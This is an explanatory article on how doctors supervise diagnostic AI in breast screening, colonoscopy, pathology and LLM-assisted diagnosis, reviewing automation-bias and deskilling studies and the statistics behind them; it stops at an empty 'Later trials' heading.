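# Doctors who oversee diagnostic AI: errors, workload, strain and loss of skill

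## What doctors do when AI reads the scan or suggests the diagnosis

Diagnostic AI is software that takes medical data, most often an image, and returns something a doctor can use to reach a diagnosis, such as a mark over a suspicious spot or a written list of possible diseases. It makes mistakes, so in most clinics a doctor checks the output, decides what happens to the patient and signs the report. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, have the most diagnostic AI to supervise. More than three-quarters of AI algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration relate to radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, an August 2026 trade-news report.

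How doctors check the software's answer differs a good deal from clinic to clinic. It depends largely on whether they see that answer before or after forming their own view of the case, and on who settles disagreements between doctor and software.

### How many doctors use it

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Seventy-two percent had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) Most of this use has little to do with diagnosis. The most common application, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, while 17% reported using AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

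Among radiologists the share is much higher. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments used AI in 2025 and 58% used it to pick out features on scans, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Every department's clinical director answered that census, so it has no sampling error, but it counts departments rather than people, and a hospital may own a tool that half its staff never open. In a survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries by the teleradiology company Everlight, 57% said they did not use AI routinely, and use ranged from 24% in Ireland to 67% in Australia, according to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (2025). In the American survey that AuntMinnie covered, 47% of 215 breast radiologists had adopted AI for cancer detection.

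### One mammogram, several ways of sharing the work

Breast screening is the best place to compare the arrangements, because researchers have tried nearly all of them there. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently read the same mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German version. Each woman has four X-ray images, two of each breast. If either radiologist finds them suspicious, both review them with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the images still look suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for ultrasound or other tests. Elsewhere a third expert or a panel settles disagreements, a step known as arbitration. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, about 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had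 cancer. A screening radiologist reads hundreds of images a week, and most show no sign of disease.

A clinic that buys an AI system can show its output on the screen while the radiologist reads the scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, calls this concurrent overlay. The radiologist can bring up heat-maps and a risk score during the ordinary read, but no score requires any action. The radiologist still decides whether the case is suspicious and signs the same report as before. Guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, published in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), treats such output as an optional aid that the radiologist may accept or overrule without giving a reason in the report. Someone who reads the report later may therefore never learn that the radiologist overruled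 the software. The marks can also draw the eye before the radiologist has finished searching the image unaided.

Clinics can avoid that by withholding the AI output until the radiologist has read the scan. In the German study, a feature called the safety net showed an alert only after the radiologist had called a scan unsuspicious that the software had rated highly suspicious. The alert outlined the region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the check came after two human readers (and a third, if they disagreed) had finished without seeing any AI output. Cases that only the software would have recalled then went to two or three senior readers, who saw the regions it had marked and made the final decision. In *AI software as a third reader in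 breast cancer screening*, the radiologists also read without seeing the AI output, and any scan with the top risk score joined the list for the consensus meeting, where they could see the AI result.

In triage, the software scores the scan before any doctor opens it, and the score determines who reads it. MASAI, a large randomized trial in Sweden, used a scale of 1 to 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 7 with no marks on the screen, one read those scoring 8 or 9 with marks, and two read those scoring 10, also with marks. Women whose scans were in the riskiest 1% were recalled unless the radiologist identified an obvious false positive. So for most women, one doctor was responsible for a reading that two would once have shared, and knew that the software had rated the scan low. The German software used a milder form of triage. It tagged 59% of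 the scans in the AI group "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, but radiologists still read all the tagged scans and found 20 cancers among them.

The software can also replace one of the two readers. EDITH, a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women, compares this with triage and with ordinary double reading. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), in the replacement arm one expert reads the mammogram first and the AI then looks for cancers the expert may have missed. In the triage arm, one expert reads each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan. All of them know the AI result, and a scan with a very high score goes to arbitration whatever the readers think. The EDITH study's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that a human expert will look at every image and that at least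 two will make the final decisions about cancer detection.

When AI replaces one of two human readers, arbitration becomes more important because that is where a human reviews the software's verdict. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this arrangement on the records of 50,000 women from two NHS centres, with 22 readers arbitrating 8,732 cases. One human plus AI did no worse overall than two humans, within the study's margin. The arbitrators rejected many of the software's false alarms, but also some recalls of women whose cancer was found later, either between screening rounds or at the next one.

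Last, the software can report some scans alone. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which AI cleared the low-risk scans by itself and radiologists read about a third of the total. Detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. No doctor signs a reading of a scan that the software has cleared. People make their decisions earlier, when they choose the product and the score below which no doctor reads a scan. For diabetic eye disease, some systems already issue results without a specialist's review.

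The choice among these arrangements affects results. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens and found that triage cut recalls by 11% compared with ordinary double reading, while detecting as many cancers. Replacing a reader with AI had no consistent effect on recalls. But most of the studies simulated these arrangements using stored mammograms and readings that radiologists had already made, so they can't show how radiologists behave when they see the AI's output.

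### Live video and written advice

In colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, some of which are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. The doctor has moments to decide whether to look more closely at a mark, then decides whether to remove the growth, and signs the procedure report. There is no second reader, and a stretch of bowel that leaves the screen unexamined may not come back into view. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

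A large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, plays a different role in diagnosis. The doctor types in a summary of the case, and the model replies in prose with possible diagnoses, reasons for and against them, and perhaps a next test. The doctor chooses whether to ask, and the answer depends on what the summary includes. The doctor still makes the diagnosis that goes in the patient's record. Access to a good model does not necessarily improve a doctor's performance. Sánchez reports a randomized trial with written cases in which physicians who could consult GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

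### Counting right and wrong answers

Studies of all these systems use the same few statistics, which are easiest to understand from a table of counts. This table covers 10,000 women whose mammograms were read by radiologists with AI support. The counts are calculated from the MASAI results as Sánchez gives them. Per 1,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers, and another 1.55 surfaced before the next round. Of the women without cancer, 98.5% were correctly cleared.

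| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Not recalled | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly detected, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, 9,771 of 9,920, or 98.5%. Prevalence is the share of the group with the disease, 80 of 10,000, or 0.8%. That is typical of screening; *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, gives a range of 0.71% to 1.22% for studies that counted cancers in the same way. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. Of the 213 women recalled, 64 had cancer, or 30%.

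Positive predictive value depends on prevalence as well as on the quality of the reading. If 1,000 of the 10,000 women had cancer, the sensitivity and specificity in the table would yield 800 true recalls and 135 false ones, raising the positive predictive value to 86%. This matters for much of the research on how AI misleads doctors, because it comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians interpret a prepared set of cases outside patient care. Such sets often contain far more disease than is found in screening. A radiologist who sees one cancer in 125 scans may respond differently to an AI mark than she would if one case in four were malignant.

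In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, the safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, and 204 led to a cancer diagnosis, a positive predictive value of about 9% for all alerts shown. The true value could be somewhat higher, because a rejected alert did not in itself lead to further tests. Even so, a radiologist using this feature has to reject most of its alerts to do the job well, and each alert concerns a scan she has just judged normal.

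### Where the worry came from

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It produces errors of commission, in which a doctor acts on a wrong suggestion, such as recalling a healthy woman because the AI marked her scan. These errors add to the 149 in the table. It also produces errors of omission, in which a doctor misses something because the AI did not flag it, and these add to the 16. Doctors can also reject correct advice, as the NHS arbitrators did when they dismissed correct recalls.

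The term came from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated cockpit aids. Pilots can make the same two errors. A crew may shut down a healthy engine because of a false warning, or miss a real fault because no warning came.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already made a broader argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She began with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

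Bainbridge argued that both duties are harder than they look. Skills deteriorate without use, so experienced operators who have spent months monitoring may perform like inexperienced ones when they take over. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. People quickly recall only the knowledge they use often, and they build that knowledge by acting and seeing the result. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

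Watching is no easier, because laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also thought it was impossible for operators to judge a computer's decisions if the plant had installed it because it decides better than they do. She thought the job was bad for the operator too, calling it "very boring but very responsible", and knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process back to manual whenever management was absent.

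Bainbridge called a job "deskilled" when monitoring had replaced its content. In medicine, the word now usually refers to the person: a clinician loses an ability after sharing the task with AI or handing it over. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from never-skilling, in which a trainee fails to acquire an ability because AI did the task during training. Bainbridge described the same problem for the next generation of operators.

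It is debatable how well her argument applies to a radiology department. She had no data on doctors, and a mammogram, unlike a chemical process, doesn't change while someone examines it. Oettl and colleagues argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once a task is completely automated, because a doctor who has to confirm or override each suggestion keeps practising. That seems true of a radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI result. It is less true where a single doctor reads the scans that the software has already rated low-risk, and hardly true where the software clears two-thirds of scans and leaves the rest to the doctor.

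## How wrong AI prompts mislead doctors reading images

To catch a cancer on a mammogram, a radiologist has to look at the right part of the image, recognise an abnormality there, and judge it suspicious enough to recall the woman. AI output can affect each step. A mark draws the radiologist's eye to one spot, and a score beside it suggests how seriously to take a shadow they may already have noticed. If the software marks most cancers, an unmarked breast is more likely to be healthy, and a sensible reader will take that into account. So wrong output misleads radiologists largely through the same habits that let them benefit from correct output.

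### Where the reader looks

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) used eye tracking to measure how AI marks change the way radiologists search images. Twelve breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, both with and without AI. The software gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100.

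The radiologists were more accurate with the AI. Their area under the curve, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, just short of statistical significance (P = .06), while specificity and reading time hardly changed.

With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, down from 11.1%, and they looked at the region of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They reached that region no sooner than they did without AI. The marks seem to have affected how long the radiologists looked at a suspicious spot more than how quickly they found it. In the Radiological Society of North America's news item *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers similarly said that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let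 them move on, and high scores prompted a second look.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and their figures support that. But the efficiency depends on the software marking the right place, because a radiologist who looks at less of the breast has fewer chances to notice a cancer the software missed.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Researchers had seen signs of trouble with older software. In a 2004 experiment, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found that readers using computer-aided detection missed more of the cancers the software had left unmarked than readers working without it. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that American centres recalled more healthy women after installing such software but did not clearly find more cancers. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared a large set of American mammograms read with and without the software and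 found no gain in accuracy. These products were much cruder than current AI, so their poor results are weak evidence about today's accuracy, though they are better evidence about how people respond to marks.

The current research starts from a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of what the image shows that guides the next step in care. The researchers simulated an AI system that suggested a category for each scan, and they controlled when it was wrong. The radiologists believed it was a real new system. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

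The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The averages for experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Average experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

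With correct suggestions, a radiologist with under three years' practice did about as well as one with fifteen. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced group got fewer than half of the scans right. Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he had expected the less experienced readers to be misled but was surprised that the experts were too. The inexperienced group followed wrong suggestions that were too high significantly more than either of the other groups did. In practice, such suggestions could lead to tests for a healthy woman.

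Every reading came with a suggestion, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the two. If those readers would have rated 60% of the scans correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the two figures swap. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong decision about the patient, because BI-RADS has separate categories for a normal breast and a plainly benign finding, and women in either group normally go back to routine screening.

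*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain, with and without AI marks. Some marks were false. In one case the software had marked an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. In the cases with false marks, the inexperienced readers rated the arteries as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced readers.

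The numbers are small, but the three groups started from almost the same point, so their later difference probably comes from how they responded to the marks. The very experienced readers apparently inspected the marked artery and trusted what they saw. This result is more encouraging than the mammography one, although it concerns only errors of commission, in which the reader has a particular spot to check.

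### Missing a cancer the AI left unmarked

Errors of omission may be harder to resist. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI product, which marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately chose cases that the software often got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 healthy scans.

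On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, equivalent to finding five or six of the cancers instead of 10. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) understates this as a fall of 32 percent. The fall was 32 percentage points, which means that with AI the readers missed about 45% of the cancers they could find unaided.

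Unlike in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the same people read the same images with and without AI help, so the comparison measures harm. The unaided round always came first, but if the readers remembered any cancers from it, that should have helped them in the second. A more serious limitation is that the readers had little experience with AI. People who used the product every day might learn what it tends to miss, or might come to trust it more.

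The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' rate of fixations, moments when the gaze settles on one place, dropped from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. According to the study, as Hall quotes it, the readers may have searched less and paused less often when the software had failed to highlight the right area. But over a 25-second reading, the drop amounts to about 11 fixations instead of 12, which seems too little to account for losing nearly half the cancers. Some readers probably looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, though an average fixation rate can't show how often that happened.

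False marks had the opposite result. On the 14 healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy scans they cleared, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. One reason may be that these scans looked suspicious even without the marks, since the unaided readers had wanted to recall about four in five of the women. The AI's scores may also have helped, because a worried radiologist might well find a score of 35% reassuring, even though this study counted it as a positive prompt. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three false marks, two scoring 35% and one scoring 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on it unaided, and only two did so with the AI.

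Experienced breast readers coped with the software's false marks but not with its missing ones. A mark is easy to check because the reader knows where to look and can compare the spot with the surrounding tissue. To check for a missing mark, she has to search the whole breast as if the software were not there, and if she does that on every scan, the software saves her very little effort.

One response is to make the software more sensitive, and Taib and colleagues do recommend setting its threshold with missed cancers in mind. A lower threshold produces more marks, though. Readings with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds, against 25 with none, according to AuntMinnie. (Scans with many marks may also be harder to read, so the marks themselves need not explain all nine seconds.)

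### Two pathology experiments with smaller effects

Two 2026 experiments with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue and increasingly use digitised slides, reported much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. This percentage matters because a genetic test can fail if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. The AI's estimates were accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

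The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it and the true value fell on the same side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant switched to the AI's side of 25%. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study's main figure for automation bias, about 7%, is those 38 changes as a share of the 560 estimates.

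This 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. The same person could estimate 24% one day and 26% another, which fall on opposite sides of the line, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. The software also improved the estimates overall, reducing their average distance from the true percentage from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

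Because the answers were percentages, Rosbach and colleagues could also measure how far people moved towards the AI's estimate. They fitted a statistical model that treats each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's original estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 and 0.44 respectively, so participants moved nearly halfway. Someone who estimated 20% and then saw an AI figure of 40% would tend to settle near 30%, on the other side of the line. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a number one has already seen. The effect was weaker but still present when the AI's advice was worse than the person's own estimate.

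The experiment also tested time pressure by putting a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Wrong changes of mind were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates in each condition), but the errors were larger with it, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The weight given to the AI's figure also rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The difference in error size is tentative because it rests on only 19 cases in each condition. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a pathologist's working day, which comes from the number of specimens still waiting.

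More experienced participants relied less on the AI, as in the mammography experiment. Those who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. But confidence in the assisted estimate was associated with relying on the AI more, so feeling certain while using AI does little to protect doctors from its errors.

The other experiment tested PulmoFoundation, an AI model for diagnosing lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized crossover trial in which eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases both with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Half the pathologists began with the AI and half without. This produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, each from the same pathologist on the same case. Accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it, and all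 eight improved.

The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted observations, or 2.3%. In 93 of the 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer. In most of those 93 cases, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI, so it had failed to help but had not misled them. In 12 observations, 0.2% of the total, a pathologist who had been right unaided adopted the AI's error. By comparison, a correct suggestion accompanied a change from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 473 observations.

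The rate of 0.2% is reassuring about the tool, but less so about the people using it. When the AI was wrong, 22 of the pathologists' diagnoses stayed right and 12 went from right to wrong, so about a third of the diagnoses that had been right became wrong. Among the NHS readers, the equivalent figure for missed cancers was about 45%. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, and since eight pathologists saw each case, the 120 wrong answers come from only 15 cases. Still, the rate appears to be low because the pathologists rarely got bad advice, not because they were especially good at resisting it. Guo and colleagues similarly credit the low harm to the model's accuracy, and they call for interfaces that help pathologists judge when to trust it.

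A less accurate model would have given the doctors more wrong predictions to catch. In another part of the same research, PulmoFoundation predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. The crossover trial did not include that task.

Pathologists in the trial also failed to use good advice. In 324 observations, the AI was right but the pathologist was wrong both without its help and with it. Far more diagnoses were wrong for this reason than because pathologists followed bad advice, so teaching them to distrust the software across the board would probably have made their results worse.

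### What test sets and simulated AI do to the numbers

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different denominators. Taib and colleagues report results for cases in which the AI had missed a cancer, while the 7% and 0.2% in the pathology studies are shares of all assisted readings. To estimate how many patients AI will harm, a clinic needs to know both how often the software is wrong and what its doctors do when that happens.

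An enriched test set, to which researchers have added extra cancers or extra AI errors, is good for studying how doctors respond to errors but can't be used to estimate how often errors occur. Without enrichment, an eye-tracking study of missed cancers would be nearly impossible. If 8 in 1,000 women had cancer and the software missed one in ten of those cancers, a researcher would need about 17,500 mammograms to collect 14 misses.

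Enrichment may also distort how readers respond, and it's hard to say in which direction. Readers who see many cancers become more suspicious and may find tumours unaided that they would have missed in an ordinary session. That would inflate the 71% and make the fall to 39% look steeper than it would be in a clinic. Frequent AI errors could have the opposite effect, because readers who notice them should start to discount the software, while those who have watched it perform well for months have little reason to. The experiments would then underestimate how much doctors rely on it in daily practice.

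Another problem with simulated AI is that researchers choose the wrong suggestions, including how plausible they are and which scans they appear on. Commercial software tends to miss subtle cancers, many of which a radiologist would also miss, so fewer of its errors could lead her to abandon a correct answer. Sánchez points out that the simulated AI's error rate in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 in 40, far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and that the experiment had no consequences for patients. He takes it as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't accept its numbers as an estimate for routine screening. His reading seems right, and much of his criticism also applies to the eye-tracking study, even though that study used real software.

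### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. On this evidence, much of what researchers call automation bias may be how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

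AI adds a new problem because one system shows the same mistake to everyone who uses it. Human colleagues make different mistakes from one another, so in double reading the second radiologist can catch what the first missed. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, agreement between pathologists rose with AI from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most of that was agreement on right answers, but when the AI was wrong, more than three-quarters of the final diagnoses matched its error.

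When two radiologists screen the same images and both see the AI's marks, a missing mark that lowers the first reader's chance of finding a tumour probably lowers the second's as well. The pair then gives less protection against missed tumours than two independent readings would. Withholding the AI output until both have finished avoids this problem.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Software can mislead doctors about some cancers and still help patients overall. Let *a* be the share of cancers that the AI flags. On those cancers the reader's sensitivity rises by some number of points, the gain, and on the others it falls by some number of points, the loss. The software increases the number of cancers found if

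*a* × gain > (1 − *a*) × loss

which is the same as saying that *a* must be greater than loss ÷ (gain + loss).

The loss in the eye-tracking study was 32 points. If the gain is 5 points, close to the overall rise in sensitivity that Gommers and colleagues observed, *a* must exceed 32 ÷ 37, or about 86%.

In a group of 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, if the AI flags 90% of the cancers, readers find 3.6 more of the 72 flagged ones and 2.6 fewer of the other 8, a net gain of one cancer. If it flags 80%, they find 3.2 more of the 64 flagged and 5.1 fewer of the other 16, a net loss of about two. In the eye-tracking study, the AI had flagged only 26 of the 40 cancers, or 65%. The researchers deliberately set that rate, so the study can't show whether the product does more good than harm in a clinic.

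The threshold is sensitive to both assumptions. The table shows the share of cancers that the AI must flag to break even.

| Loss on cancers the AI misses | Gain of 5 points | Gain of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 32 points | 86% | 76% |
| 16 points | 76% | 62% |
| 8 points | 62% | 44% |

Both inputs are uncertain. The estimate of the loss comes from 10 people reading 14 cancers. The gain of 5 points is probably too low, because Gommers and colleagues averaged the rise over all the cancers in their set, including any that the AI had missed. The formula also ignores healthy women recalled because of false marks.

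The MASAI trial, which randomized more than 100,000 women, measured the net result directly. Sánchez reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, with no difference in specificity. The programme's gains more than offset any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI had not flagged them, but the loss on those unflagged cancers could still have been large. If the software flagged 90% of cancers and the loss on the rest really was 32 points, a gain of 11 points on the flagged ones would produce the difference that the trial found. This is only a rough check, since MASAI also changed how many radiologists read each scan.

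The value of *a* can change after a favourable trial, because an update to the mammography machine or to the AI can change how many cancers the software flags. According to Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial on the eye-tracking study that even experienced colleagues might overlook such a change once they are used to good performance. The change would be hard to notice because a scan with a cancer that the software no longer flags is displayed like any other unmarked scan.

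## How wrong written advice from AI misleads doctors

A radiologist who doubts an AI mark on a scan can often check it in seconds by looking at the tissue underneath. Written advice from a large language model (LLM) takes more work to check. If the model suggests heart failure in a breathless patient with swollen ankles, the doctor has to do most of the work of diagnosing the patient without the model, considering what else could cause both symptoms, how likely each cause is in this patient, and which tests would tell them apart.

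Wrong advice can also look well supported. The same symptoms often fit several diseases, so a model can support a wrong diagnosis with true facts about the patient. If the model's list leaves out the right diagnosis, the doctor has to think of it unprompted. A radiologist who worries that the AI failed to mark something on a mammogram can search the rest of the image. Sánchez cites research suggesting that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as biased thinking does. A doctor who doesn't know a rare disease well enough to suspect it is unlikely to notice that the model left it out.

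Some statements in the text are as easy to check as a mark. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the model wrote that a patient had a fever. One doctor checked the case notes, which gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the model corrected itself. But the doctor still had to work out which diagnoses become less likely without a fever.

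### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) report a randomized trial of what happens when such advice is wrong. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training that covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from short written descriptions. They could use their ordinary references and, if they wished, read recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

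Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's registration, sets out the scoring rules. Participants listed their three leading diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. All of these earned points, so a doctor who chose the wrong disease could still get much of the score.

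| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few doctors.

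The averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the whole difference came from the three altered cases, and doctors with wrong advice would have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those, instead of about 90%. They would have lost nearly a third of their correct diagnoses, close to the share that pathologists lost in the trial by Guo and colleagues. This estimate is rough because a doctor who spotted one error may have started to distrust the good advice too, which would spread the harm over all six cases.

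Participants didn't have to read the advice, and about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. The wrong advice can't have misled those who never looked at it, so the loss among those who did was probably larger than the averages show.

The trial can't show whether the training helped doctors resist flawed advice, because everyone in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done much worse on the same cases, or no worse. Researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained doctors and compare how much worse each group did because of it. The result does show that doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a further safeguard in 72 AI-trained physicians.

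The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors with partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. The researchers chose how many errors to plant, so the result, like those of the mammography experiments, can't be used to estimate how many patients an LLM would harm.

### Correct advice that made little difference

Doctors can also go wrong by disregarding good advice. That could be harmful, because they make many mistakes without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of adults in US outpatient care, or 12 million people, each year.

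The best-known example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). They gave 50 US physicians, nearly half of them still in specialist training, an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes. One group had ordinary references such as medical databases and Google, and the other also had GPT-4. The vignettes described real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

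The physicians with GPT-4 scored barely higher than those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the difference between the two physician groups ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

Some of the physicians probably rejected correct advice. But many may never have received the answer that earned the model 92% on its own, because they wrote their own prompts, while the model was tested alone with a prompt the researchers had refined. Goh and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation. More than a quarter of the participants had used an LLM at most once. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a doctor ignored a good answer or never got one.

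The scoring may also have widened the gap. Of the 19 points for each case, 15 were for the three candidate diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and only four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. An LLM can write out the evidence at length in seconds, while a doctor with ten minutes for the case may know a relevant finding and not bother to write it down. On the final diagnosis alone, the physicians with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

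GPT-4 didn't clearly save time either. Physicians took a median of 519 seconds per case with it and 565 without it, again a difference that chance could explain. This may be because reading and checking the advice took almost as long as thinking the case through, but the trial didn't time the checking separately.

There is clearer evidence from image reading that doctors discount good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, who described an experiment in which an AI model outperformed most of 227 radiologists but did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

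### Later trials

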